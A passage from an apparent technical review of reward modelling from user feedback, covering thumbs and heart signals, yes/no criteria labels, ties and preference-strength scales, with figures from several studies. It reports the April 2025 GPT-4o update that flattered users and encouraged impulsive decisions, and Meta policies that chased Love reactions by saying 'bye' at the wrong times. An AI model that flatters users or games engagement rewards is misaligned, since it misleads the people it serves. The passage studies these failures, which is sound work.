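The researchers simulated user feedback by taking scored answers from a public dataset and counting 5 out of 5 as a thumbs up and anything lower as a thumbs down. They then trained a small model and compared its answers with GPT-3.5's. The model won 12.2% of these comparisons when trained with plain cross-entropy, 13.8% with only the shift added, 14.8% with only the reweighting added, and 16.2% with both. KTO looked weaker than in its own paper. On Anthropic's paired data, it improved on the starting model by only about half as much as DPO did, and it failed to improve the small model on two of three sets of simulated feedback.

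In *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) later tested KTO and BCO for training a model to write like a particular person. They had no clicks to learn from, so they counted that person's past texts as thumbs up and other people's texts as thumbs down. On all five writing tasks, both methods produced text that shared fewer words with the person's real writing than text from a model simply fine-tuned on the person's own texts. On product reviews, the overlap score was 0.319 for fine-tuning, 0.315 for BCO and 0.298 for KTO.

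The researchers blame the negative examples, which were other people's reviews rather than bad ones. Training against them also penalises the features that all good reviews share. Developers make a similar but less extreme mistake when they count a user's silence as disapproval.

### Who reacts, and what silence means

When a developer asks annotators to judge a fixed set of answers, the developer decides which answers get judged, whereas with a feedback button the user decides. The developer then receives a thumbs up only if an answer satisfies the user and the user chooses to click.

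Suppose an answer satisfies 90% of users, but only 1% of satisfied users click, while 10% of dissatisfied users do. Out of 1,000 users, 9 give a thumbs up and 10 give a thumbs down. A classifier trained only on these clicks would predict 47% approval instead of 90%. If dissatisfied users are ten times as likely to click for every answer, each answer's log-odds score falls by the same 2.3 points and the ranking stays the same. The ranking can be wrong if that ratio varies with the kind of answer.

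Labelling silent users 0 doesn't avoid this. A silent user may be satisfied but busy, may have left disappointed, or may not know the button exists. Suppose a correct explanation satisfies 80% of users and a warm goodbye satisfies 60%, but only one in 2,000 satisfied users reacts to the explanation, while one in 300 reacts to the goodbye. The explanation then gets a reaction 0.04% of the time and the goodbye 0.2% of the time. A reward model that predicts reactions will score the goodbye higher, although it satisfied fewer people. Nobody can detect this mistake from the logs, because they don't record what the silent users thought.

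### Meta's Love reactions

Han and colleagues tried this on a large scale with Meta AI, a chatbot whose users can press and hold a message to attach a heart, called a Love reaction. About 0.1% of messages receive one. The researchers chose hearts over thumbs partly because hearts better predicted continued use. When the share of a new user's first-day messages with a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. The same increase in thumbs up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs down with 7% lower odds. These correlations may not be causal, since people who already like a chatbot may send more hearts.

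Researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a message would get a heart. A heart counted as 1 and everything else, including no reaction, as 0. Because hearts are rare, the researchers added extra copies or examples of messages with hearts until these made up 10% of the training set. When tested on later conversations, the model scored messages with hearts higher than messages without them 85% of the time.

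The hearts clustered in emotional conversations with the chatbot, recommendations and personal writing, and people often sent one to end a chat on a friendly note. This made them far from a random sample of satisfied users. The reward model gave low scores to justified refusals, which users rarely reward, and was poor at telling true answers from false ones. The researchers concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style.

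The reward model predicted Love reactions well. Researchers used it to score ten versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts, and the average scores had a 0.95 correlation with the change in Love reactions when real users tried each version. None of the ten versions had been trained directly to get Love reactions, so this result alone didn't show what would happen when one was.

The researchers then trained three policies, varying only the weight on predicted hearts and keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety fixed. Each policy answered at least a million real prompts.

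| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in Love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The aggressive policy's 28% increase amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 37%, while the moderate policy's runs from just under 1% to 19%. These intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one user may send many. The moderate policy's gain is doubtful as a result, but the aggressive policy's is large enough to take seriously.

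Han and colleagues describe the aggressive policy's helpfulness score as 16% lower. That percentage is hard to interpret because the score comes from a Bradley–Terry model, whose zero point is arbitrary. The reward gap of 0.25 is more informative. It means that the baseline's answer would win about 56% of paired choices, which is a noticeable loss for the aggressive policy but less dramatic than a 16% drop sounds.

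The policies trained to get hearts became more cheerful and gained most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. They also asked about half as many follow-up questions. People had sent hearts as they left satisfying conversations, so messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to get one, and the policies learned to say it at the wrong time. One reply to a user's greeting said how nice it had been to chat. The aggressive policy said "bye" turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish.

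The reward model still predicted hearts fairly well. Its average score rose by 18% for the moderate policy and 33% for the aggressive one, fairly close to the real increases in hearts. The problem was that hearts are a poor measure of a good answer, so predicting them better wouldn't have solved it. The researchers suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high.

Ma and colleagues offer a more general way to handle missing verdicts, by treating the supposed negatives as a mixture of good and bad examples. If a share α of the mixture is really good, they estimate the loss on the truly bad part as

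(U − αG) / (1 − α),

where U is the average loss from calling the whole mixture bad, and G is the average loss from calling the known good examples bad. They replace a negative result with zero to keep training stable. On product reviews, this raised the overlap score to 0.353, above plain fine-tuning and both older methods.

A developer could apply the same correction to responses that users left unrated, but it would need to estimate how many of those users were satisfied. The known good responses would also have to resemble the good responses among the unrated ones. Meta's hearts probably don't meet that condition, because they went disproportionately to warm and final-sounding messages, while many users who gave no rating presumably got a plain, correct answer and moved on.

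### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of training on thumbs up and thumbs down is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

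OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the next day and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction when it collects and uses feedback. In the copy on its community forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May. In it, OpenAI said the update "introduced an additional reward signal based on user feedback", namely thumbs up and thumbs down from ChatGPT. The company said this signal was often useful, since a thumbs down usually means that something went wrong.

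The update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change, including the thumbs signal, may have contributed to the problem once they were combined. It believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. It added that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. OpenAI didn't report the weight of the thumbs signal or describe a test without it, so outsiders can't tell how much it contributed.

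Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher whose comments appear in *GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem*, understood the GPT-4o update to be the first time the company had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward, and said that using them at all was risky. In its 2 May statement, OpenAI described the ratings as an additional signal in this update, but did not say this was the first time it had trained on them.

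OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users before release, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive user results. These live tests normally measure thumbs up and down, side-by-side preferences and usage. If users tend to reward agreement, a model that has learned to agree with them will also do well on a test that uses their thumbs up and down as a measure.

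## Does it help to ask yes/no about one stated criterion?

Asking about one criterion probably helps when the criterion is concrete. A thumbs down shows that a user disliked an answer, but not whether the cause was a wrong fact, a missing step or a cold tone. People agree fairly well on narrower questions, such as "Does the answer contain incorrect information?", when they can check the answer quickly. Reward models trained on separate criteria have also outperformed ones trained on overall paired choices. In the main study, however, a language model inferred the yes/no labels from people's written comments.

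Under the threshold model, a concrete question should give steadier labels because strict and lenient annotators disagree mainly about answers close to their thresholds. If thresholds range from −1 to 1, every annotator says yes at least 98% of the time to an answer that scores 5. When the question is whether an answer names South Africa's current president, nearly every answer is far above or far below the threshold, so strictness hardly matters. "Is the answer concise?" also covers a single criterion, but many answers will fall near the threshold, and annotators will disagree about them much as they do with "is this good?"

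### RLBFF: yes/no labels from written comments

In *RLBFF* (reinforcement learning with binary flexible feedback, 2025), Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a reward model to judge an answer against any criterion stated in words, whereas KTO learns from verdicts without the reasons for them. The researchers couldn't find a suitable dataset, so they made one from HelpSteer3-Feedback, a public collection of 40,821 samples. Each sample has a prompt, two answers and up to three comments of 50 to 250 words on each answer.

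The researchers gave each comment to DeepSeek V3, a language model, and asked it to list the criteria the annotator had applied. For each criterion, the model had to quote a supporting passage and mark the criterion as met, not met or partly met. In one example, an annotator wrote that some corrected code would be better with inline comments, which the model recorded as "includes inline comments: no".

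A program then compared each quotation with the original comment and removed the 2.2% of criteria whose quotation didn't plausibly come from it. The researchers also dropped "helpfulness", because it is an overall verdict, and the 13.8% of criteria marked as partly met, because "partly" could mean anything from 10% to 90%.

The last filter was by far the strictest. A second model converted each criterion into numbers that represent its meaning, so that similar criteria, such as "accuracy" and "correctness", got similar numbers. A criterion was kept only if every other annotator had named a similar one. The process cut 1.2 million criteria to about 100,000, or about 33,000 after counting the three annotators' versions as one. This removes one annotator's quirks, but also real errors that only one careful annotator noticed. The paper describes how the criteria were matched, but not whether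 the annotators' verdicts also had to match.

Three volunteers checked 126 of the extracted labels against the comments, and their majority view agreed with the extraction 88.9% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two people, was 0.447, which the researchers call moderate agreement. These figures measure how well DeepSeek read the comments. The annotators who wrote the comments never answered the extracted questions, so RLBFF doesn't show that people answer such questions more consistently than they make paired choices.

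### Results against a Bradley–Terry model

The researchers trained a Llama model with 70 billion parameters to answer yes or no when given a prompt, an answer and a criterion. The reward is

reward = log P(yes) − log P(no).

A 90% chance of a yes gives a reward of 2.2, and a 50% chance gives 0. A classifier trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels learns the same kind of score, but here the score also depends on the stated criterion.

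For comparison, they trained a Bradley–Terry model on paired choices between the same answers. They tested both models on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, two public benchmarks that mostly measure whether a reward model can pick the correct answer.

| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, overall paired choices | 78.5% | 68.9% |
| Yes/no, trained on helpfulness only | 79.9% | 71.4% |
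| Yes/no, trained on many criteria, tested on accuracy only | 81.9% | 70.9% |
| Yes/no, trained on many criteria, tested on one chosen for each type of question | 83.6% | 76.3% |

The best version beats the Bradley–Terry model by 5.1 points on RM-Bench and 7.4 on JudgeBench. Training on yes/no labels for helpfulness, without separate criteria, accounts for 1.4 and 2.5 points of that lead. Much of the rest depends on the criterion used in the test. When Wang and colleagues used "accuracy of information" for every question, the lead on JudgeBench shrank to 2 points.

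In the best version, the researchers chose a criterion to suit each type of question, an advantage the Bradley–Terry model didn't have. For JudgeBench's reasoning questions they list "ethical compliance", an odd choice that they don't explain. The model ranked 74.5% of those pairs correctly, compared with 69.4% when the criterion was accuracy, which was the same as the Bradley–Terry model. The list may contain a mistake, or the phrase may have helped for reasons unrelated to its meaning.

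The advantage was also much smaller, about 1 point on each benchmark, when they started from a model with 8 billion parameters.

Agreement between annotators mattered more than the amount of data, up to a point. Loosening the standard for matching criteria increased the training set from 33,000 to 95,000 samples but lowered accuracy on JudgeBench to 72.3%. A stricter standard left 11,000 samples and resulted in 73.7% accuracy.

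The researchers also tested whether it mattered that 64.6% of the labels were "yes". They discarded labels at random until each criterion had as many yeses as noes. Accuracy fell to 81.5% on RM-Bench and stayed the same on JudgeBench, so they concluded that the imbalance did little harm. But balancing the labels removed more than half the data, which could have lowered accuracy by itself or hidden a benefit of balancing.

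Training a policy, Qwen3-32B, with this method raised its score on Arena Hard v2, a set of difficult questions with a language model as judge, from 44.0 to 55.6. Training with the Bradley–Terry model raised it only to 47.5. But the yes/no reward model in this experiment was a different one that wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict, so the 8-point difference can't be attributed to the criteria alone.

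### The human labels behind PrincipleBench

The team built PrincipleBench to test qualities other than correctness, using labels that people had given directly. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) includes the guidelines for collecting these labels. For each answer, annotators ticked whichever of twelve boxes applied, such as "contains incorrect information" or "contains repetitions". An unticked box is weaker evidence than an explicit "no", because the annotator may not have looked for that fault.

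PrincipleBench uses seven of the boxes. The researchers kept a label only if all three annotators agreed, and kept a pair only if one answer met the criterion and the other didn't, which left 487 pairs. If each annotator were right 80% of the time and made mistakes independently, all three would agree on 52% of items and be right on 98% of those. The remaining labels are very reliable, but they come from the easier cases, and the researchers don't report how many labels they discarded.

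The yes/no model ranked 91.6% of the pairs correctly and the Bradley–Terry model 89.5%, a difference of about ten pairs. The yes/no model's clearest lead was on repetition, where it ranked every pair correctly and the Bradley–Terry model ranked 89.7% correctly. On the accuracy criterion, the Bradley–Terry model was slightly ahead, by 91.5% to 89.4%. The Bradley–Terry model scored this well without seeing the criterion, presumably because an answer that repeats itself or misses a requirement is usually worse overall. The benchmark is therefore a weak test of whether a reward model can judge criteria separately when they conflict.

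### Do people agree on single criteria?

*InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct comparison. It breaks 500 instructions into 2,250 yes/no questions. For a request to write ten one-sentence hotel reviews, the questions include whether there are exactly ten reviews and whether each is one sentence long. Three experts first scored answers from 1 to 5 and then answered the questions. They agreed with each other more on the questions than on the scores, especially for complicated instructions.

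Two features of the design favour the yes/no questions. The experts always answered them second, when they were already familiar with the answer they were judging. The researchers also compared a single score with the share of questions that got a yes. For complicated instructions, that share averages about six judgements, so it should be steadier.

Other results suggest that agreement depends on how easy the criterion is to check. In *TRACE Bench* (2026), a test of role-playing chatbots, seven annotators marked 600 checklist items as completed or failed, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.73. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowd workers whether answers contained any of ten types of error. Chance-corrected agreement (AC1) ranged from 0.64 for factual errors, which take work to check, to 0.94 for refusals to answer, which are easy to spot.

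Hosking and colleagues had a separate group rate the same answers for overall quality. Refusals lowered those ratings most, and factual errors had a much smaller effect. Asking directly about facts therefore provides information that is mostly missing from an overall rating.

But even when annotators are asked about one criterion, an answer's other qualities can affect their judgement. The researchers included some answers written for a different prompt. These were irrelevant but no less likely to be true, yet annotators marked them as containing more factual errors and more contradictions. The annotators seem to have decided that these answers were bad and then found faults to match. They also missed more factual errors in answers that sounded assertive, judging by the researchers' own careful labels.

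*Towards an Automatic Turing Test* (2017) had less success asking people several separate questions about each chatbot reply. Even after the question about how informative a reply was had been reworded, agreement on it reached a kappa of only 0.31. The study kept only the overall score because it was unclear how much the other questions added.

### What a yes or no leaves out

Many criteria are matters of degree. Under the InFoBench rules, even a small deviation counts as a no, so a set of hotel reviews with one overlong review gets the same label as a set with ten. The guidelines in *HelpSteer3-Preference* compare two answers about who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. One correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong, while the other names England with the right date and city. Both get a tick for containing incorrect information, but annotators are supposed to prefer the first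 because the user asked about the winner. To train a reward model on the ticks alone, someone would have to decide how much each error matters.

Forcing a judgement of degree into two values can also make annotators look more consistent. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), two people labelled a language model's output on a five-level scale with a kappa of about 0.5 (the paper gives both 0.45 and 0.54). When the researchers merged the five levels into two, kappa for the same judgements rose to 0.68. Merging removed disagreements over neighbouring levels, along with the detail those levels recorded.

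Some cases fit neither yes nor no. In *OCTAVE* (2026), a test of browser games written by language models, annotators could answer "indeterminate" when asked whether a game met a stated requirement. They did so for 66 of 307 requirements, or 21.5%. A strict yes/no format would have forced them to guess in those cases.

It is also easy to choose bad criteria. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) describes a prompt that asks which programming language a piece of code is in. One checklist item was whether the answer identified the "printf" function as characteristic of C. The prompt did not ask for that, and a correct one-word answer would fail that item. Using the checklist moved one model's scores further from human judgements but moved two other models' scores closer.

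RLBFF avoids this problem by taking its criteria from what annotators wrote, but people may not write down everything that sways them. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), only 5.9% of annotators' written reasons mentioned style and 1.4% mentioned sycophantic factors, such as agreement with the prompt, although earlier research had found that both substantially influence human judgements. The paper takes the low figures as a sign that annotators followed the guidance to focus on substance. But the annotators may equally have been unaware of these influences, in which case criteria extracted from their comments would miss them.

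A poor answer can score well even on well-chosen criteria. *RPC-Bench* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a question whose full answer has five points, and a reply that states four of them three times each. The reply is entirely correct and covers 80% of the material, so its F1 score, which combines correctness and coverage, is 89%, but it is tedious to read. Adding a question about repetition would catch this fault, but not others that the criteria leave out.

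### Paired choices on one criterion

A paired choice can also name a criterion, as in "which answer is more accurate?" Annotators then don't have to decide how accurate an answer must be to earn a "yes", and their choices preserve some differences of degree. If two sets of hotel reviews are both wrong, for example, an annotator can still pick the less wrong one. The best test so far, in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), involves robots rather than text. Annotators watched pairs of videos and chose the better one on each of several criteria, such as speed or hygiene. For some tasks, they named the criteria themselves. The reward model used the Bradley–Terry loss with the criterion as an extra input.

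An overall choice can be hard to make when one robot picks up toast with its gripper, which is unhygienic, and another uses a spatula but drops the toast. Separate questions let the annotator record both faults. Across four real tasks, policies trained on answers to separate questions had an average success rate of 75%, compared with 34% for policies trained on a roughly equal number of overall choices. Labeling was also about 1.85 times as fast per label, according to Torne and colleagues, because annotators gave several labels per viewing.

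The labels may not account for all of the improvement, because the policy also received a separate score for each criterion and could optimize for all of them at once, whereas the comparison policy had only one score. In a simulated task of moving objects into boxes, the gap was 84% to 79%, within the margin of error. The researchers don't report how often annotators agreed, so it remains unknown whether naming a criterion makes paired choices more consistent.

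## Should annotators be allowed to call a tie or say how much better?

Letting annotators call a tie is probably worthwhile, as long as they can separately say that they can't judge. Without a tie option, a choice between two equally good answers looks the same in the training data as a clear preference. Rating how much better one answer is records more detail, but training on that detail has brought only small and uneven gains in tests with human labels. Gains have been larger in tests with simulated annotators, who use the rating scale exactly as the training method assumes.

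### What forced choice does to near-equal answers

*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) argues for a tie option using an example from Anthropic's public preference data. The prompt asks for help with an outdoor running routine. One answer asks what kind of running the user is interested in, and the other asks what kind of program the user is looking for. The annotator had to pick one and picked the first. Ten reward models trained on the data gave the two answers an average reward gap of 0.003, which means either answer was about equally likely to be preferred.

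But a small gap doesn't prove that people would have no preference. In another of their examples, a user asks about the themes of *Oliver Twist*, and one answer lists several while the other rambles about poverty. The average gap was 0.0, but many readers would surely prefer the list. Reward models can give similar scores to answers that people see as different, so it is safer to ask annotators about ties than to infer them from small gaps.

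Some developers leave out the tie option. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, NVIDIA gave annotators six options, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", with no neutral option. The researchers wanted annotators to look harder for differences instead of staying neutral. When they averaged the labels, 22% of pairs still came out at zero, for example because two annotators slightly preferred one answer and a third slightly preferred the other. The researchers left these pairs out of training.

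They also found some support for forcing a choice. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, the combined label still favoured one of them in 45.5% of cases, which suggests that paired choices can capture differences too small to show up on a five-point scale. But the way they combined the labels could have produced some of these preferences. Three to five annotators judged each pair, and the researchers kept the three most similar labels. If five people chose between the two "slightly better" options by flipping coins, at least three would always match, and the pair would appear to have a clear winner.

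### The Bradley–Terry model with ties

Two statisticians, Rao and Kupper, extended the Bradley–Terry model to ties in 1967:

P(A wins) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + θe^(r_B))
P(B wins) = e^(r_B) / (e^(r_B) + θe^(r_A))
P(tie) = 1 − P(A wins) − P(B wins)

The constant θ controls how readily annotators call a tie. When θ is 1, they never do, and the formula reduces to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. Two equally good answers tie with probability (θ − 1)/(θ + 1), which is one third when θ is 2 and two thirds when θ is 5.

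Suppose θ is 2 and A scores 1 point higher than B. A then wins 57.6% of the time, B wins 15.5%, and the remaining 26.9% are ties. If there is no tie button and everyone who would have pressed it picks at random, A gains half the ties and wins 71% of the time. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model fitted to these choices gives a reward gap of log(0.71/0.29), or 0.90, instead of 1.

The better answer still scores higher, but the gap between their scores is too small. Small gaps shrink by a larger percentage than large ones. With θ at 2, a gap of 1 shrinks by 10% and a gap of 5 by 4%. With θ at 5, a gap of 1 shrinks by 42%. This could affect the policy, because training weighs differences in reward against the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If the reward gap is too small, the policy moves towards a slightly better answer less than it should.

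The shrinkage depends on annotators picking at random when they would rather call a tie, but they may follow a slight preference instead. The tie model is equivalent to one in which an annotator forms a noisy impression of the reward gap and calls a tie when that impression is close to zero. If the annotator had to choose and went with the sign of that impression, A would win 73% of the time, as in the ordinary model, and the gap wouldn't shrink.

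Liu, Ge and Zhu ran three sets of experiments, none of which used human tie labels. In the first, they simulated annotators who followed the tie model. A reward model that used the tie labels estimated the true gaps more accurately than an ordinary one trained on randomly split ties. Its average error was lower by 0.02 when θ was 2 and by 0.04 when θ was 10.

They then adjusted DPO's loss to correct for the supposed shrinkage in Anthropic's forced-choice data. With a very small model, setting θ to 5 raised accuracy on new pairs from 53% to 60%. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the corrected version won 56% of comparisons against ordinary DPO when Llama 3 was the judge and 54% when Qwen2 was. These figures exclude ties and cases where the judge refused to answer.

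For the last set, the researchers asked the same two language models which of the 160,000 pairs in Anthropic's data contained two equally good responses. Llama marked 847 pairs as ties, and Qwen marked 3,553. The researchers then trained one policy with the tie model and another with ordinary DPO, varying the share of tied pairs in the training data. The tie model's advantage grew with that share and was clearest when every pair was a tie.

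That last result is weak evidence about what a policy can learn from ties. DPO gives every answer a score of zero at the start of training, which already makes a tie as likely as possible, so training only on ties should leave the policy roughly unchanged. The comparison was therefore roughly between the starting model and a model trained on forced choices between near-equal answers. The starting model did better, which suggests that the forced choices did some harm.

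### Three ways to use a strength scale

Paired choices remove the effect of an annotator's threshold, but a strength scale introduces new thresholds, since each person must decide where "slightly better" ends and "much better" begins. Wang and colleagues saw signs of this in HelpSteer3-Preference. One contractor's labels for the general, science and coding prompts clustered around "better" in either direction, while another's labels for the multilingual prompts clustered around zero. The contractors may have trained their annotators differently, but the multilingual prompts may also have been easier, leaving smaller differences between the answers.

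The simplest way to handle strength is to discard it and train on winners and losers. Another is to require a larger reward gap for stronger preferences, using the loss

−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m),

where the margin m might be 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". *HelpSteer2-Preference* also introduced a variant that multiplies the ordinary loss by m, which is like including a "much better" pair three times.

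A third approach turns each label into a probability z that A is better. "Much better" might become 1, "slightly better" 0.75 and a tie 0.5. The loss is then

−z log σ(r_A − r_B) − (1 − z) log σ(r_B − r_A).

The table shows how hard each method pushes to widen the gap when the preferred answer is already 1 point ahead.

| Method | "Slightly better" | "Much better" |
|---|---|---|
| Discard the strength | 0.27 | 0.27 |
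| Require a larger gap | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Multiply the loss | 0.27 | 0.81 |
| Use graded probabilities | 0.02 | 0.27 |

With graded probabilities, training widens the reward gap on a "slightly better" pair until it reaches 1.1, where the model predicts a 75% chance of choosing the preferred answer. Above 1.1, training narrows the gap. With the other three methods, the push to widen the gap weakens as the gap grows, but it never reverses unless some labels favour the other answer.

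### Does strength improve the trained model?

*HelpSteer2-Preference* compared the first three methods by training reward models on about 6,800 human-labelled pairs and testing them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs with known better answers. The models scored 91.5% without strength, 91.5% with margins and 92.7% with the multiplied loss. Starting from a model already trained on helpfulness ratings raised the scores to 92.7%, 93.0% and 93.7%, respectively.

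Multiplying the loss added about 1 point both times, and margins added little or nothing. Even that gain may not mean the reward model is better. In their later paper on HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues call RewardBench "no longer relevant" for the strongest reward models, because top scores exceed 95% and superficial clues reveal some of the answers. In the maths questions, for example, the preferred answers put the result in a box and the rejected ones put it after a heading. When NVIDIA trained policies with DPO versions of the same three methods, the policies scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena Hard, with margins of error of almost 3 points.

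*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) reports a similar comparison on HelpSteer3 that included graded probabilities. The researchers trained policies of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters and used a separate reward model to compare their answers with those of ordinary DPO on 800 prompts. Policies trained with margins of 1, 2 and 3 won 51% of comparisons at 1 billion parameters and 55% at 8 billion. Policies trained on graded probabilities won 49% and 46%. Each figure has a margin of error of about 3.4 points, so only the two results at 8 billion parameters differ clearly from 50%.

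This was a weak test of grading because the target probabilities for the three strengths were all high, at 90%, 98.8% and 99.9%. The researchers had tried four sets of targets on other prompts and kept the least graded one. They also trained each policy only once, so another run might have ranked the methods differently.

In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) report much better results for graded probabilities. They object to common practice at large developers, citing Llama 3. Meta's annotators chose among four strengths of preference for that model, and Meta merged the top two and discarded the pairs with weaker preferences. Liu, Pan and colleagues suggest defining the options in numbers instead, so that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that answer. Their method assumes that labels average out to the true share of people who prefer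 a given answer, however many options the scale has.

To test this, the researchers used a large reward model as a simulated annotator. For each pair, it gave a probability that response A was better, which they converted to labels with two, three or five levels. They trained two small reward models on each set of labels, five times each, and tested them on RewardBench.

| Labels | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
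|---|---|---|
| A or B | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| A, tie or B | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the improvement came from adding the tie. But on new pairs from the same source as the training data, the choice of labels changed accuracy by less than 1 point.

The simulation favours finer scales by design. Suppose 80% of people prefer A. With two options, the simulated annotator picks A 80% of the time and B 20%. With three, it picks A 60% of the time and a tie 40%, and never picks B. If A counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and B as 0, both sets of labels average 0.8, but the variance of a single label falls from 0.16 to 0.06. Human annotators who disagree wouldn't stop choosing B when given the option of a tie.

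The researchers also varied the share of ties while keeping the number of training pairs at 32,768. On new pairs from the same source, Llama's accuracy rose from 92.2% with no ties to 93.4% when half the pairs were ties, and Gemma's rose from 93.6% to 95.3%. On RewardBench, the results varied by a point or two with no clear pattern. When every pair was a tie, both models did no better than guessing, because a reward model can fit those pairs perfectly by giving every answer the same score.

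Ties had a clearer effect on the size of the gaps. Gemma's average loss against the simulated annotator's probabilities was 6.48 without ties, far worse than the 0.69 it would get by assigning 50–50 to every pair. The model had learned very large gaps and was badly wrong on some pairs. When a quarter of the pairs were ties, the loss fell to 0.60.

Liu, Pan and colleagues argue that the Bradley–Terry model with ties is unnecessary because it adds a constant to tune and a reward model doesn't have to predict how often people call a tie. They instead count a tie as half a vote for each answer, as Christiano and colleagues did with video clips. In the worked example with θ at 2, half votes give the same fitted gap of 0.90 as random choices, but with less random error. That gap is correct if it should reflect how many people would pick A when forced to choose at random between near-equal answers,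 but too small if it should reflect the underlying difference in quality that the tie model assumes.

### Do stronger judgements predict agreement?

If strength ratings are meaningful, an annotator should be more likely to agree with other annotators' choice of winner when they call it "much better" than when they call it "slightly better". Khorasani and colleagues tested this on 2,559 pairs from HelpSteer3. They held out one annotator's label at a time and kept the cases in which the remaining annotators agreed on the winner. The held-out annotator picked the same winner in 96.4% of 3,236 labels when the others' average strength rating was between 1 and 1.5, and in all 3,929 labels when it was higher.

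The perfect agreement follows from how NVIDIA prepared the data. Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar labels for each pair and dropped the pair if those labels were more than 2 points apart on the scale from −3 to 3. If two annotators called A "better" (2) and the third slightly preferred B (−1), the labels were 3 points apart and the pair was dropped. An opposite label could remain only alongside two "slightly better" labels. NVIDIA says the public release contains preferences from up to three annotators per pair, so the discarded labels aren't available to check.

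This filter therefore guaranteed agreement at the higher strengths before the audit began, and it could account for the entire 3.6-point difference between strong and weak judgements. A similar filter in *HelpSteer2-Preference* raised kappa from 0.49 to 0.84. A fair audit would need the annotators' original labels or a second round of labels from the same annotators.

Khorasani and colleagues warn that their audit doesn't show that strength ratings are calibrated measures of confidence, or that the steps on the scale are equally large. Strength and confidence can differ greatly. An annotator may be certain that A is slightly better because the two answers are identical except for a typo in B. Another may call A "much better" because its argument sounds stronger, without being sure that the argument is correct. Treating "slightly better" as a 75% chance that A is better makes sense if the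 annotator has doubts like the second one's, but it understates the first annotator's certainty.

### "Equal", "both bad" and "cannot judge"

An annotator may decline to pick a winner for several reasons, and each calls for different treatment. If the answers are equally good, the reward model should score them about the same. If both are bad, one may still be better than the other, but it is more useful to know that neither is good enough to show a user. If the annotator can't judge the answers because they are in an unfamiliar language or rely on advanced mathematics, the label contains no information about quality.

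Putting all three on one "tie" button can badly distort the reward gap. Suppose 100 people compare two mathematical proofs, A and B. Forty understand them, and 36 of those pick A. The other 60 can't follow either proof and press "tie". If the developer counts each tie as half a vote, A gets 66 votes out of 100, for a reward gap of 0.66. Counting only the 40 people who understood the proofs gives a gap of 2.2. Discarding all ties would fix this case but would also throw away pairs that really are equal.

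Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by offering separate options for "equal" and "cannot compare". NVIDIA's annotators could choose "Neither response is valid" when both answers were so bad that picking a winner was pointless, and in *HelpSteer2-Preference* they could also skip pairs they couldn't rate. But the researchers excluded the "neither" labels from training, so a pair of terrible answers lost labels just as a pair that nobody understood did. For HelpSteer3, they removed the whole pair if even one annotator chose "neither". This probably removes many prompts that current models handle badly, where developers most need to know that both answers failed.

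Some training software also treats a tie as missing data. When a pair has an overall preference of zero, NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.data.hf_datasets.helpsteer3* enters the first answer as both the chosen and the rejected one. The two scores are then always equal, so the pair has no effect on training. Counting the tie as half a vote for each answer would train the model to score them about equally.

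Sliders can record these distinctions without extra buttons. In *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation*, Du (2025) had annotators set how strongly they supported and opposed each answer. The two figures could total at most 100%, and the remainder counted as hesitation. A neutral annotator might enter 40% support and 40% opposition, leaving 20% hesitation, while an uncertain one might enter 30% and 20%, leaving 50%. Strong opposition to both answers would show that the annotator considers both bad.

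Du compared this method with binary choices and a five-point scale, and reported average agreement of 0.79 for the sliders, 0.72 for the scale and 0.67 for binary choices. Annotators using the sliders were also the fastest, at 38 seconds per example compared with 45 for binary choices. But each method had a different group of only five annotators, so the sliders' better results could be due to a more careful group.

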